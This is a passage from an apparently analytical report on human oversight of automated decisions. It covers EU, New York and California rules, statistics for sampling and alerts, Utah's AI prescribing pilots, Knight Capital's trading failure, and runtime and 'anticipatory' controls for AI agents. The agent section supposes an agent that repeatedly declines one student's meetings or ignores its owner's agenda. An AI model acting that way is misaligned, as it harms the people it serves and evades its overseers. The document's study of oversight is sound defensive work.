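The draft is less convincing on summaries. The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits, because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. But a handler with too many cases may read only the summary. If it omits a diagnosis, the handler could refuse benefits even though the tool never recommended a refusal. Even a handler who opens the reports may miss the omission, as clinicians often did when checking AI-written text. Since classification depends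 on the tool's intended purpose, the provider might keep its exemption even if its customers skip the review that justifies it.

As of early December 2026, the guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May still appear to be a draft. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reports that there is no formal timetable for adoption. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year. A court could still read the exemptions more broadly or more narrowly than the guidelines do.

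### Narrow definitions in New York and California

In the United States, the definition of an automated tool can determine whether a law applies. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated employment decision tools. Employers must have the tool independently audited for bias, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city, but the law does not require human review.

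The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. Under the city's narrow interpretation, an employer is covered only if it relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer can therefore stay outside the law by giving the tool's score no more weight than the interview, as long as it doesn't use the score to overrule other conclusions. Applicants can't see how much weight the employer gave to each.

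To test the law's effect, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues worked with 155 student investigators to search for the required documents from 391 employers (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether the absence of documents is lawful.

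Nearly all the published audits also reported that each group's selection rate was at least 80% of the most selected group's rate, the usual threshold below which discrimination is suspected. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them, which would produce much the same public record.

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. Weak enforcement therefore explains part of the problem, but a narrow definition makes enforcement harder because inspectors must first learn how each employer uses its tool.

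California's privacy regulator also narrowed its definition of automated decision-making technology. An earlier draft covered technology that substantially facilitated human decisions. The final rules, approved in September 2025, cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that use it for significant decisions, such as those about lending or employment, must comply from 1 January 2027. Their duties include telling people about the technology and, with some exceptions, letting them opt out.

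Under the final rules, human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who only clicks through a list of scores would not meet these conditions, so a business could not avoid the rules by calling the scores advice. But the rules set no minimum time for the analysis, and the business is the first to judge whether its reviewers qualify.

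California's separate employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, also cover systems that facilitate human decisions. If a manager properly reviews each candidate, an employer's CV-ranking tool could fall outside the privacy rules, but the employer could still be liable if its use of the tool discriminates. Under this broader definition, the employer has less reason to argue about whether the tool makes the decision or only helps.

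### How to recognise a relabelled decision

The European cases suggest a practical test for whether a system really supports a decision. It does not depend on the name of the system or on what the organisation's policy says about it. An inspector could follow some real cases from the system's output to the final result and ask:

- What happens if nobody acts? If the system's output takes effect by default, the system has made the decision.
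- Does anyone examine the cases it rejects or ranks low? If a recruiter reads the top 20 of 500 applications, the software has decided the other 480.
- Does the output have significant consequences before a person steps in? It might freeze a payment or send investigators to someone's home.
- Would the result change if the output were different but the rest of the file stayed the same?

The last question is the hardest to answer from ordinary records. Reviewers may agree with a score because they follow it, or because they examined the file and reached the same conclusion. A lender can separate these explanations with an experiment. It makes two copies of each of 200 old loan files, one with a low score and one with a high score, and gives them to different reviewers. Nothing else in the copies differs, and the results don't affect real applicants. Then:

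influence of the score = share refused with a low score − share refused with a high score

If reviewers refuse 94% of files when the files show a low score, and 10% when those same files show a high score, the difference is 84 percentage points, and the score in effect determines most of these decisions. If the refusal rates are 48% and 36%, the difference is only 12 points, and other information matters more.

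The experiment gives better evidence than an override rate, but it has limits. A useful score should have some influence, and no law sets a maximum. The lender also needs to choose a realistic mix of files, since reviewers may rely more on the score in borderline cases. If a changed score clearly contradicts the rest of the file, reviewers may notice that something is wrong.

The same type of tool can pass or fail depending on how people use it:

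| What the organisation calls it | What happens in practice | What it really is |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score | The bank refuses almost everyone below a certain score | A decision |
| Credit score | Staff examine each applicant's finances and often disagree with the score | Decision support |
| Candidate ranking | Recruiters never open the low-ranked applications | A decision for the candidates they don't read |
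| Fraud flag | An official examines the case before anything else happens | Usually decision support |
| Fraud flag | The system stops the person's payments until someone has time to look | A decision |
| Case summary | The case handler reads only the summary | Possibly a decision, if an omission determines the result |

An organisation whose system passes this test has a good argument that it isn't making solely automated decisions under the GDPR, though the AI Act's high-risk rules may still apply.

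## Sampling, alerts and review after the fact

A lender that can't review every decision can still have staff watch how the system behaves overall, look at the cases that set off an alert, or examine some decisions afterwards. This takes far fewer reviewers, but the system decides most cases without anyone looking at them.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the change as one from a "gate" to a "switch". An employee is a gate if a loan offer can't go out until they approve it, and a switch if offers go out automatically but they can step in to stop or change them. An employee who steps in before a refusal takes effect can change the result for that applicant. Someone who reads the file a week later can improve how the system treats later applicants, and the lender may still reverse the old refusal, though only after the applicant has lived with it for a week.

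### The draft European standard

European standards bodies are drafting a standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the English draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Providers still lack a harmonised standard for oversight, and this draft will become one if the standards bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

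Human oversight only recently got its own document within the standard. In February 2026, *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, still placed it in Part 1, with logging and transparency. In March, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Serbia's standards institute ISS, listed a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. By August, Part 3's title mentioned only oversight.

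DIN sells the draft but publishes its table of contents for free. The headings show which problems the drafters took up, but not what they would require. One clause is called "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters evidently expect that people won't be able to intervene in time in some systems. It is unclear from the heading whether a provider may then sell the system with other safeguards or has to redesign it. Article 14 of the AI Act leaves the same question open, so this clause, which is about a page long at most, may be the most important in the draft.

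Neighbouring clauses cover the "reaction timeframe" and "overload and conflict". The DIN list then gives three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, whereas the Act itself refers only to awareness of it. For biometric identification, the headings include technical prevention of unreviewed outputs and mechanisms to keep reviewers independent.

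The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of BSI, the British standards body, lists four comments on the draft. Neither that page nor DIN's gives a result of the enquiry, and the text may still change. Nannini and colleagues report that the European bodies agreed to publish six of the most delayed AI standards directly after a positive enquiry vote, aiming for the end of 2026. They agreed to this before Part 3 became a separate document, so it is unclear whether the plan applies to it.

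An international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, covers similar topics. Its German comment period ended in February 2026, according to DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). ISS's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes the draft as guidance on controlling and monitoring AI systems for organisations of all types. The European draft also contains requirements, is aimed mainly at organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service, and has an annex that matches its clauses to the AI Act. A bank that only uses AI may therefore find the international document more practical. Following it would not give a provider the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard.

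### Watching the whole system

In continuous monitoring, someone watches the system's totals and trends while it runs and acts when a figure looks wrong. They don't see individual applicants.

Suppose the lender's system makes 200,000 decisions a day around the clock and refuses 5% of applicants. That is about 417 refusals an hour, and chance alone will usually move the figure by 20 or so. If a faulty update raises the refusal rate to 6%, the hourly count rises to 500, which should stand out within an hour. The employee can then halt the system or restore the previous version, but by then it will have refused about 83 more people than usual. Nobody reviewing individual files would have spotted the change so quickly, since each additional refusal could look reasonable on its own.

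Monitoring misses errors that don't change the totals. If the system wrongly refuses 500 people and wrongly accepts 500 others, the refusal rate is the same as if it had made no errors. The lender can break the figures down by region, age or type of income, which helps if the errors fall on one group, but not if they are scattered. Monitoring also misses faults that were there from the first day, because they look normal.

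Supervising is also hard because, as Baum and Laux point out, a supervisor has to stay alert without the engagement that comes from taking part in the decisions. Some systems, such as automatic emergency braking in cars, act too fast for a supervisor to intervene, although people can adjust the braking's sensitivity beforehand.

### Alerts and false alarms

An alert sends a particular case to a person, for instance because information is missing, the sum is unusually large or the system is unsure of its answer. The reviewer can open the file and may also see what set off the alert. The reviewer can still change the outcome if the system holds the case until the review, but can only try to reverse it if the system has already acted.

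The difficulty is choosing how sensitive the alerts should be. Suppose 1% of the lender's 200,000 daily decisions are wrong, which is 2,000 errors. A sensitive alert catches 80% of them but also goes off for 5% of the correct decisions:

alerts per day = 2,000 × 80% + 198,000 × 5% = 1,600 + 9,900 = 11,500

Only about 14% of these alerts concern a real error. Ten reviewers spending four minutes on each case can handle 1,050 a day, so they would immediately fall behind or start dismissing alerts unread. The lender could make the alert less sensitive, so that it catches 25% of errors and flags 0.25% of correct decisions. Reviewers could handle the resulting 995 alerts a day, about half of them genuine, but 1,500 errors a day would then pass without an alert.

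Alerts also depend on the system, or a second one, detecting that something may be wrong, so a confident mistake doesn't trigger one. A company may also have reason to prefer fewer alerts, because each one takes staff time. Utah's AI office says it writes its agreements on medical AI so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases to a person.

An inspector can easily confirm that a system has alerts, but it is harder to confirm that people respond to them well. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expects compliance tests to range from checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a specific setting. To test its alerts, the lender could plant known errors, then count how many trigger an alert and how many of those the reviewers correct.

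### Looking back at finished decisions

Retrospective review starts on a schedule, or after a complaint or an incident. The reviewer works from the logs and the file, and sometimes knows things nobody knew at the time of the decision, such as whether a borrower repaid. Nobody is waiting for an answer, so the reviewer is under less pressure to agree with the system.

How much a reviewer can undo depends on the decision. A lender can refund a fee it charged by mistake, or invite a wrongly refused applicant to reapply, but other harm may become permanent before anyone reviews the decision. The interval between reviews should therefore be shorter than the time harm takes to become permanent.

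Repairing the system does more good than correcting a single decision. Gaube and colleagues list responses such as retraining the model, redesigning alerts, restricting where the system is used, or suspending it. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the EDPS's oversight checklist includes a root-cause analysis after failures. For example, a reviewer who finds that the system refused an applicant after misreading a foreign payslip could search the records for every other foreign payslip, which may help hundreds of people instead of one.

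Known outcomes can also mislead. The lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a review based on defaults will reveal people the system should have refused but almost none it should have accepted.

A lender can also delay its decisions until a sample has been reviewed. It could hold each day's letters overnight, check a random 300 and release the batch only if they are all correct. Factories have long tested goods this way. A batch with 1% of decisions wrong would pass only about 5% of the time. But a batch with 0.1% wrong would still fail about 26% of the time, so the lender would often hold up good decisions.

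### What a random sample can show

If a fraction p of all decisions are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no errors is:

chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A reviewer who finds no errors in 300 random cases can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below roughly 1%. If it were higher, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time. A handy approximation for the upper limit is 3 ÷ n. For a system that makes 200,000 decisions a day, clean samples of different sizes leave room for:

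| Random cases checked, no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible | Wrong decisions per day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 5,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 1,050 | 0.28% | 570 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |

The lender can't claim, from 300 cases without errors, that its system hardly ever makes mistakes. 2,000 people a day could still be receiving wrong decisions, though the real number may be far lower, even zero.

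The number of cases in the sample matters much more than the share of decisions it covers. A lender can learn nearly as much from 300 random cases when it has made two million decisions as when it has made 200,000. At four minutes per case, three reviewers can check 300 cases in a day, but checking 3,000 would take 29 reviewers. Smaller teams can combine their results over several days, as long as neither the system nor the mix of applicants changes during that time.

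If the sample does contain errors, the estimate is still rough. Three errors in 300 cases give an estimated error rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 400 to 5,800 wrong decisions a day.

All these figures hold only if reviewers recognise every error they see, and the experiments on human review give little reason to expect that. If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of about 3.3%, or 6,600 wrong decisions a day. The lender can measure the catch rate by planting errors among the cases, then correct the figures for it. It could also have reviewers decide the sampled cases without seeing the system's answer. That would be far too slow for all 200,000 decisions but is feasible for 300.

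A random sample can miss errors that affect a small group. Suppose 2% of applicants have foreign qualifications and the system gets 10% of their cases wrong. That makes 400 wrong decisions a day, yet a sample of 300 will include only about six of these applicants and has a 55% chance of containing none of the errors. Drawing a separate sample of 300 from that group solves this problem.

Rare faults take time to find for the same reason. If a fault affects one decision in a thousand, a daily random sample of 300 cases has a 26% chance of including an affected decision. On average, the system would have made nearly 800 wrong decisions by the end of the day a reviewer first saw one. Alerts may find such a fault sooner if somebody anticipated it. But the cases that alerts select can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because they are unusual. An organisation that wants to catch errors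 and also know how many it misses needs both alerts and random samples.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

The US state of Utah is trying out a gradual move from approval to sampling. In October 2026, it authorised the company Nolla Health to let an AI issue first prescriptions for acne. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, reports the company's plan:

| Patients | What physicians review | When | Minimum duration |
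|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, by two physicians independently | Before it reaches the patient | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | Every case | Afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A 10% sample, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | Monthly for the sample | None given |

Nolla's AI can advance only if it agrees with the physicians 95% of the time, causes no serious adverse events, and receives the state's written approval. Given the minimum durations, sampling can't begin before the end of December 2026.

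Utah can also tighten the review again. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Nolla must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours. This pauses the AI's independent prescribing and puts physicians back in charge of every prescription. The office also limits the AI to low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, and the system blocks or refers minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. Most mistakes should be easy to undo, since a patient can stop using a cream. The same stages would be much harder to defend for a drug that could cause permanent damage within a day.

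Meeting the thresholds is less reassuring than it sounds. If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, Nolla meets the 95% agreement target, but the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 10%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 3%. If none of 500 patients has one, the upper limit falls to 0.6%.

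A 10% sample may also be too small at first. If Nolla issues 200 prescriptions a month, physicians will check 20, and even if they find no errors, the true error rate could still be 14%. At 3,000 a month they would check 300, and finding no errors could rule out a rate much above 1%. A minimum number of checked cases would give better protection in the early months than a fixed percentage.

Utah set stricter targets for Legion Health, whose AI only renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 renewals, which they review beforehand, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The company moves to monthly random samples only after meeting both targets, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Oddly, an AI that starts new acne treatments faces a lower threshold, although acne creams are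 less risky than psychiatric drugs and physicians may reasonably disagree about which cream to use.

The first results come from Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for common chronic conditions. In its first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When a physician asked for more information instead of approving, a second physician looked at the case. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician thought it was. This method can only raise the rate, because no second physician checked the renewals that the first had approved. The sample was small, and the physicians themselves supplied the data. They had also seen the AI's recommendation, so some of the agreement may be deference.

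Utah later changed the requirements Doctronic's AI must meet to operate independently. At first, it could advance after 250 filled prescriptions in total. Now it needs 250 for each group of medications, so a good record with common blood pressure tablets no longer counts towards its independence with a rarely prescribed drug.

Test results also lose their value when the product changes. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, has warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly alters its tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. A lender has the same problem whenever it updates its scoring model. It should then treat the old samples as evidence about the old model and, if the change is major, return to closer review.

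Utah's Medical Board has raised concerns about how physicians supervise the prescribing pilots, but the state has still expanded the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review.

Every prescription in these pilots is issued under a physician's licence, but in the sampling stage the physician will not have seen about 90% of them. This could make the physician a "liability sponge" for the company. Utah has tried to limit that risk by requiring companies to have insurance or funds of their own to cover harm from the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for such harm in its terms of service.

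### When sampling satisfies the law

Utah publicly relaxed its own rules for one company for 12 months, but it didn't declare that a 10% sample amounts to a physician's decision in every case. An organisation without such an agreement has to work out what sampling achieves under the rules that already bind it.

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, sampling can be part of human oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. The European draft standard supports this reading by listing retrospective review among its oversight measures, though a draft has no legal force. Sampling alone is unlikely to be enough, because someone must also be able to override an output and stop the system, which a monthly sample does not allow. Sampling is also a poor fit for high-risk uses where one error can do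 irreversible harm.

Nobody has settled how effective the oversight must be. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is prepared and positioned to reduce the risks "substantially", and they admit it is difficult to say how much reduction is enough. A lender that samples 300 cases a day can at least show a regulator an estimated error rate and what it did about the errors.

Sampling works differently under Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns the decision about each person. If an employee properly examines a sampled file before a refusal letter goes out, that decision had meaningful human involvement. If the employee examines it a week later, the refusal was already solely automated when it took effect. Decisions outside the sample remain solely automated, which is also the position in the ICO's draft guidance on spot checks.

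Holding the whole batch overnight would not change this. The employee who releases 200,000 letters after checking 300 is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because no letter goes out without their approval. But the employee knows nothing about the other 199,700 applicants, so they can't have taken a meaningful part in those decisions.

Baum and Laux argue that good oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the human presence that Article 22 seems to require. This is convincing if the alternative is rubber-stamping, but less so if it is the meaningful involvement that regulators now expect. Oversight by sampling also offers little to a wrongly refused applicant whose file was not in the sample.

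| Rule | Does sampling satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22(1) and UK GDPR Article 22A | Only for cases that someone properly reviews before the decision takes effect |
| GDPR Article 22(3), human intervention on request | No, because everyone who asks must get a person |
| AI Act Article 14 | Possibly, if it suits the risk and people can also override and stop the system |
| AI Act Article 14(5), biometric matches | No, because two people must confirm each match before anyone acts on it |
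| ISO/IEC 42001 | It can, if the organisation has chosen sampling as a control on the basis of its risk assessment |

A lender can combine these methods lawfully if it has a valid exception for solely automated decisions, such as necessity for a contract. If it refuses 10,000 of its 200,000 daily applicants and one in ten of them asks for a human, reviewing those 1,000 cases at four minutes each takes 67 hours. A random sample of 300 takes another 20. Thirteen reviewers could do that work, while reviewing every application would take 1,900, though contested refusals will probably need more than four minutes each. Without a valid exception, nearly all of the 10,000 refusals would breach Article 22, even if the sampling were perfect.

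## Pre-set limits, stop controls and automated checkers

When nobody can review a system's decisions one by one, people can still set limits in advance on what it may do, and have software enforce those limits and check the results. Algorithmic trading has worked this way for years. A trading algorithm can send thousands of orders in the time it takes a trader to read one, so regulators don't expect anyone to approve each order and instead regulate testing, limits and emergency controls.

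### How trading firms control their algorithms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets the EU rules for investment firms that use algorithmic trading. It divides the work between staff and software:

| When | Control | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Tests away from the live market, formal authorisation, and limits on prices, order sizes, positions and trading venues | Staff |
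| Before each order | Checks on price, value, volume and number of messages | Software |
| After a set number of repetitions | Automatic shutdown | Software, until a designated employee restarts it |
| During trading | Monitoring, with alerts within five seconds | Staff, using software |
| In an emergency | Immediate cancellation of unexecuted orders | Staff with access to the "kill functionality" |
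| Every year | Validation, and stress tests at twice the recent peak volume | Staff |

The automatic shutdown is safer than an ordinary stop button because it works even if nobody is watching. A person has to act only to restart the algorithm. The kill function can cancel waiting orders but can't undo completed trades.

Staff may let a blocked order through only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. Humans therefore still review a few unusual orders. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor the algorithm.

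In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that are reasonably designed to block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits. The controls must also block orders that look like mistakes, such as those that are far too large or duplicate earlier ones. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

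### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how software at the US broker Knight Capital began sending unintended orders on 1 August 2012.

Knight used a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

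In late July 2012, a Knight technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server, and without its counter it kept trading.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short, and it lost over $460 million.

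That is nearly 1,500 trades a second, far too many for anyone to approve individually. But Knight's staff had several other chances to prevent or limit the damage:

- A second technician could have checked the installation. The SEC thinks that this simple step might have prevented the whole incident.
- Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
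- Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account soon after the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit either.
- Engineers tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg there too.

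Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. If they all went into that account, it passed its limit within about a second, and an automatic block could have stopped the orders almost immediately.

Knight's staff had assessed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they met the new rule. But the staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013).

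### What other organisations can learn from trading

Knight's case supports moving human review to a point where people have time for it. Nobody could have reviewed 4 million trades, but a colleague could easily have checked one software installation. An organisation that can't review its AI system's decisions may still be able to review every change to the system.

The case also shows why a limit should trigger a block as well as a warning. At Knight's average pace, an alert sent right at the EU's five-second deadline would have arrived after about 7,400 trades. Staff also need instructions on when to use a stop control. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its engineers no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and the engineers kept looking for the cause while the losses grew.

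Knight lacked several of these controls, so its failure is stronger evidence that firms need them than that the controls work. Trading also suits such controls unusually well, because a firm with a faulty algorithm may lose its own money within minutes. A lender that wrongly refuses a good customer loses a little profit and probably never finds out, so it has less reason to set strict limits.

The legal position also differs, because neither the EU regulation nor the US rule required firms to review each order, so automatic limits didn't replace a legally required human decision. A lender can't use such limits to avoid Article 22(1) of the GDPR, because the employee who sets a limit takes no part in later decisions about particular applicants. Similarly, the ICO doesn't count designing a system as involvement in its later decisions.

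### Why fair treatment is harder to put into a limit

Software can check an order's price and size before sending it, because it already has both numbers. If the limit is slightly too strict, the firm loses a trade or sends the order again. Unfair treatment is harder for software to check, because it often becomes visible only across many cases and people disagree about how to measure it.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups. In the first group, 60 would repay a loan, and in the second, 50 would. The lender sets a limit that stops its system if the groups' acceptance rates differ by more than five percentage points. A perfect system would accept exactly the people who would repay, so its acceptance rates would differ by ten points and the limit would stop it. A much worse system could stay within the limit by accepting 50 applicants who would repay from the first group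 and choosing 50 from the second by lottery. The lottery would turn away about 25 people who would have repaid.

The lender might prefer to limit how many reliable applicants the system refuses in each group, but it can't calculate that figure directly, since refused applicants never get a loan to repay.

Limits that contain the damage are easier to write. The lender in the monitoring example refuses about 417 people an hour. Its software could hold back further refusals once it reaches 500 in an hour, until a designated employee has found out why. It could also be prevented from automatically refusing anyone whose payslip is unreadable or whose records disagree. Such limits would catch some sudden faults and prevent some obvious mistakes, but they would miss discrimination that has been in the system since its first day.

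### Anticipatory oversight of AI agents

An AI agent's tasks vary more than a trading algorithm's, so a few numerical limits may not be enough. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that the person responsible for an agent give it a "normative agenda" before it starts. The agenda sets out rules, values and priorities, and when the agent must hand a matter to a person. Afterwards, the responsible person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

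Their example is an agent that handles correspondence for the leader of a research group. It answers routine messages, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If the leader had to approve each one, the agent would be of little use. But if she only looked at totals, she might not notice that the agent had repeatedly declined meetings with one student, who now has no supervision. The agenda could list supervising students as a priority, and the leader could later check whether the agent had followed it.

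Managers already delegate work to people in much this way. But a human assistant picks up many unwritten expectations from colleagues and can explain how they understood an instruction. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent's owner has to state more of these expectations explicitly.

This can go wrong in four ways. The leader may leave something important out of the agenda, the software may fail to turn the agenda into usable instructions, the agent may not follow them, or nobody may read the records afterwards. The leader is mainly responsible for the first and last, and the provider for the other two. A lender could divide responsibility the same way when it investigates an agent's mistake, instead of blaming the employee closest to it.

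Article 14 of the AI Act covers oversight while a system is in use. Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight fits this article because setting the agenda and inspecting the results are recurring parts of the agent's operation. They connect it to several abilities in Article 14(4), including monitoring the system, overriding its output and stopping it.

This is convincing if the person can also step in while the agent is working. An agenda alone is not enough, because Article 14(4)(d) covers the power to override the output "in any particular situation", and nobody can foresee every situation. Baum and colleagues accept this and present the agenda as an addition to alerts and human intervention. Automation bias also remains a problem, since the person inspecting the records may too readily accept the agent's reasons for its actions.

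A deployer that writes an agenda may also take on new duties. Under the AI Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider. Baum and colleagues say it is still unclear whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification.

They also warn of "oversight theatre", in which an organisation has an impressive agenda and regular inspections but neither affects what the agent does. Their paper is philosophical and reports no experiments, so it gives no figure for how many records a person could inspect before losing concentration. They think current agents probably don't meet their conditions. If high-risk agents can't be overseen effectively unless they meet those conditions, organisations should wait before deploying them.

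### Runtime policies

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose software that checks each of an agent's actions before the agent carries it out, taking into account what the agent has already done. Reading a confidential database and emailing a customer may each be harmless, but an agent that does the first and then the second might disclose confidential data. Ordinary access rights usually can't prevent this, because they allow or forbid each type of action regardless of what came before. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but can't block it.

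An organisation might adopt policies such as these:

- A high-risk agent may not contact anyone outside the organisation until a person has approved it.
- An agent that has seen confidential data from a bank's advisory department may not use data from its trading department.
- The more sensitive the data an agent has read, the higher the risk score for sending anything outside.
- The risk score rises with each step, so that a task can't run on indefinitely.

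The software can allow an action, pause it to ask a person, or block it and end the task. Each policy gives the action a score between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the action would break that policy. The software combines the scores as follows:

combined score = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If ten policies each give an action a score of 5%, the combined score is about 40%. An organisation that pauses every action above 30% would pause this one, even though each individual score was low. The formula assumes that the policies' risks are independent. If all ten scores are based on the same fact, the true probability of a violation could be as low as 5%.

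Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that adding policies can block useful work, and recommend running new ones without enforcement at first. They add that current scores only indicate how serious a concern is, because nobody has enough data to turn them into reliable probabilities. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, whose product the paper uses as its example.

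Runtime policies can support Article 14 by pausing risky actions for a person to approve. They can also enforce a duty to review, for instance by withholding a biometric match until two people have confirmed it.

Kaptein and colleagues write that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. It seems to fail the letter too, because the article requires effective oversight, which a reviewer with far too many requests can't provide. The organisation still has to choose policies that produce no more requests than its staff can handle.

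### Whether an AI checker can replace a person

Kaptein and colleagues want their policies to give the same answer for the same facts, so that an auditor can reproduce each result. Many organisations instead use a second AI model to check the first, a practice that Kaptein and colleagues call "all the rage". The software company that He and colleagues studied, for example, moved much of its code review to AI tools.

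The AI Act does not allow a deployer to hand over oversight completely to an AI checker. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to "natural persons", the legal term for human beings. An AI checker doesn't qualify, however accurate it is, but it can help the people assigned to oversight by picking out doubtful cases or finding relevant evidence. It can't replace either of the two people Article 14(5) requires for biometric matches.

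Adding an automated checker does not take a decision outside Article 22(1) of the GDPR either, because a decision made by one automated system and checked by another is still solely automated. The checker also cannot provide the human intervention that Article 22(3) guarantees. Under ISO/IEC 42001, however, an organisation can choose an automated check as one of its controls.

### User complaints under the Digital Services Act

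The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, applies a similar rule to millions of cases. Platforms may use software to remove posts or suspend accounts, but users can complain about these decisions free of charge. Article 20(6), reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

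An AI checker therefore can't decide complaints alone, but how much the staff must do is less clear. "Supervision" could mean that they oversee the process and examine only some complaints, but the ban on solely automated decisions suggests that a person must take part in each one. This stricter reading seems to fit the text better, because both conditions apply to the decisions themselves and not just to the complaints system.

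The number of complaints is enormous. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the reports of very large platforms for the second half of 2025:

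| Service | Complaints | Share reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| All services that reported outcomes | 45.3 million | 39.1% |

These figures don't show how often the platforms' first decisions were wrong, because people are more likely to complain about a bad decision. They also don't show how many of the complaints a human reviewed. A high reversal rate isn't proof of human review, because a platform could reverse millions of decisions by running a better model on the same posts.

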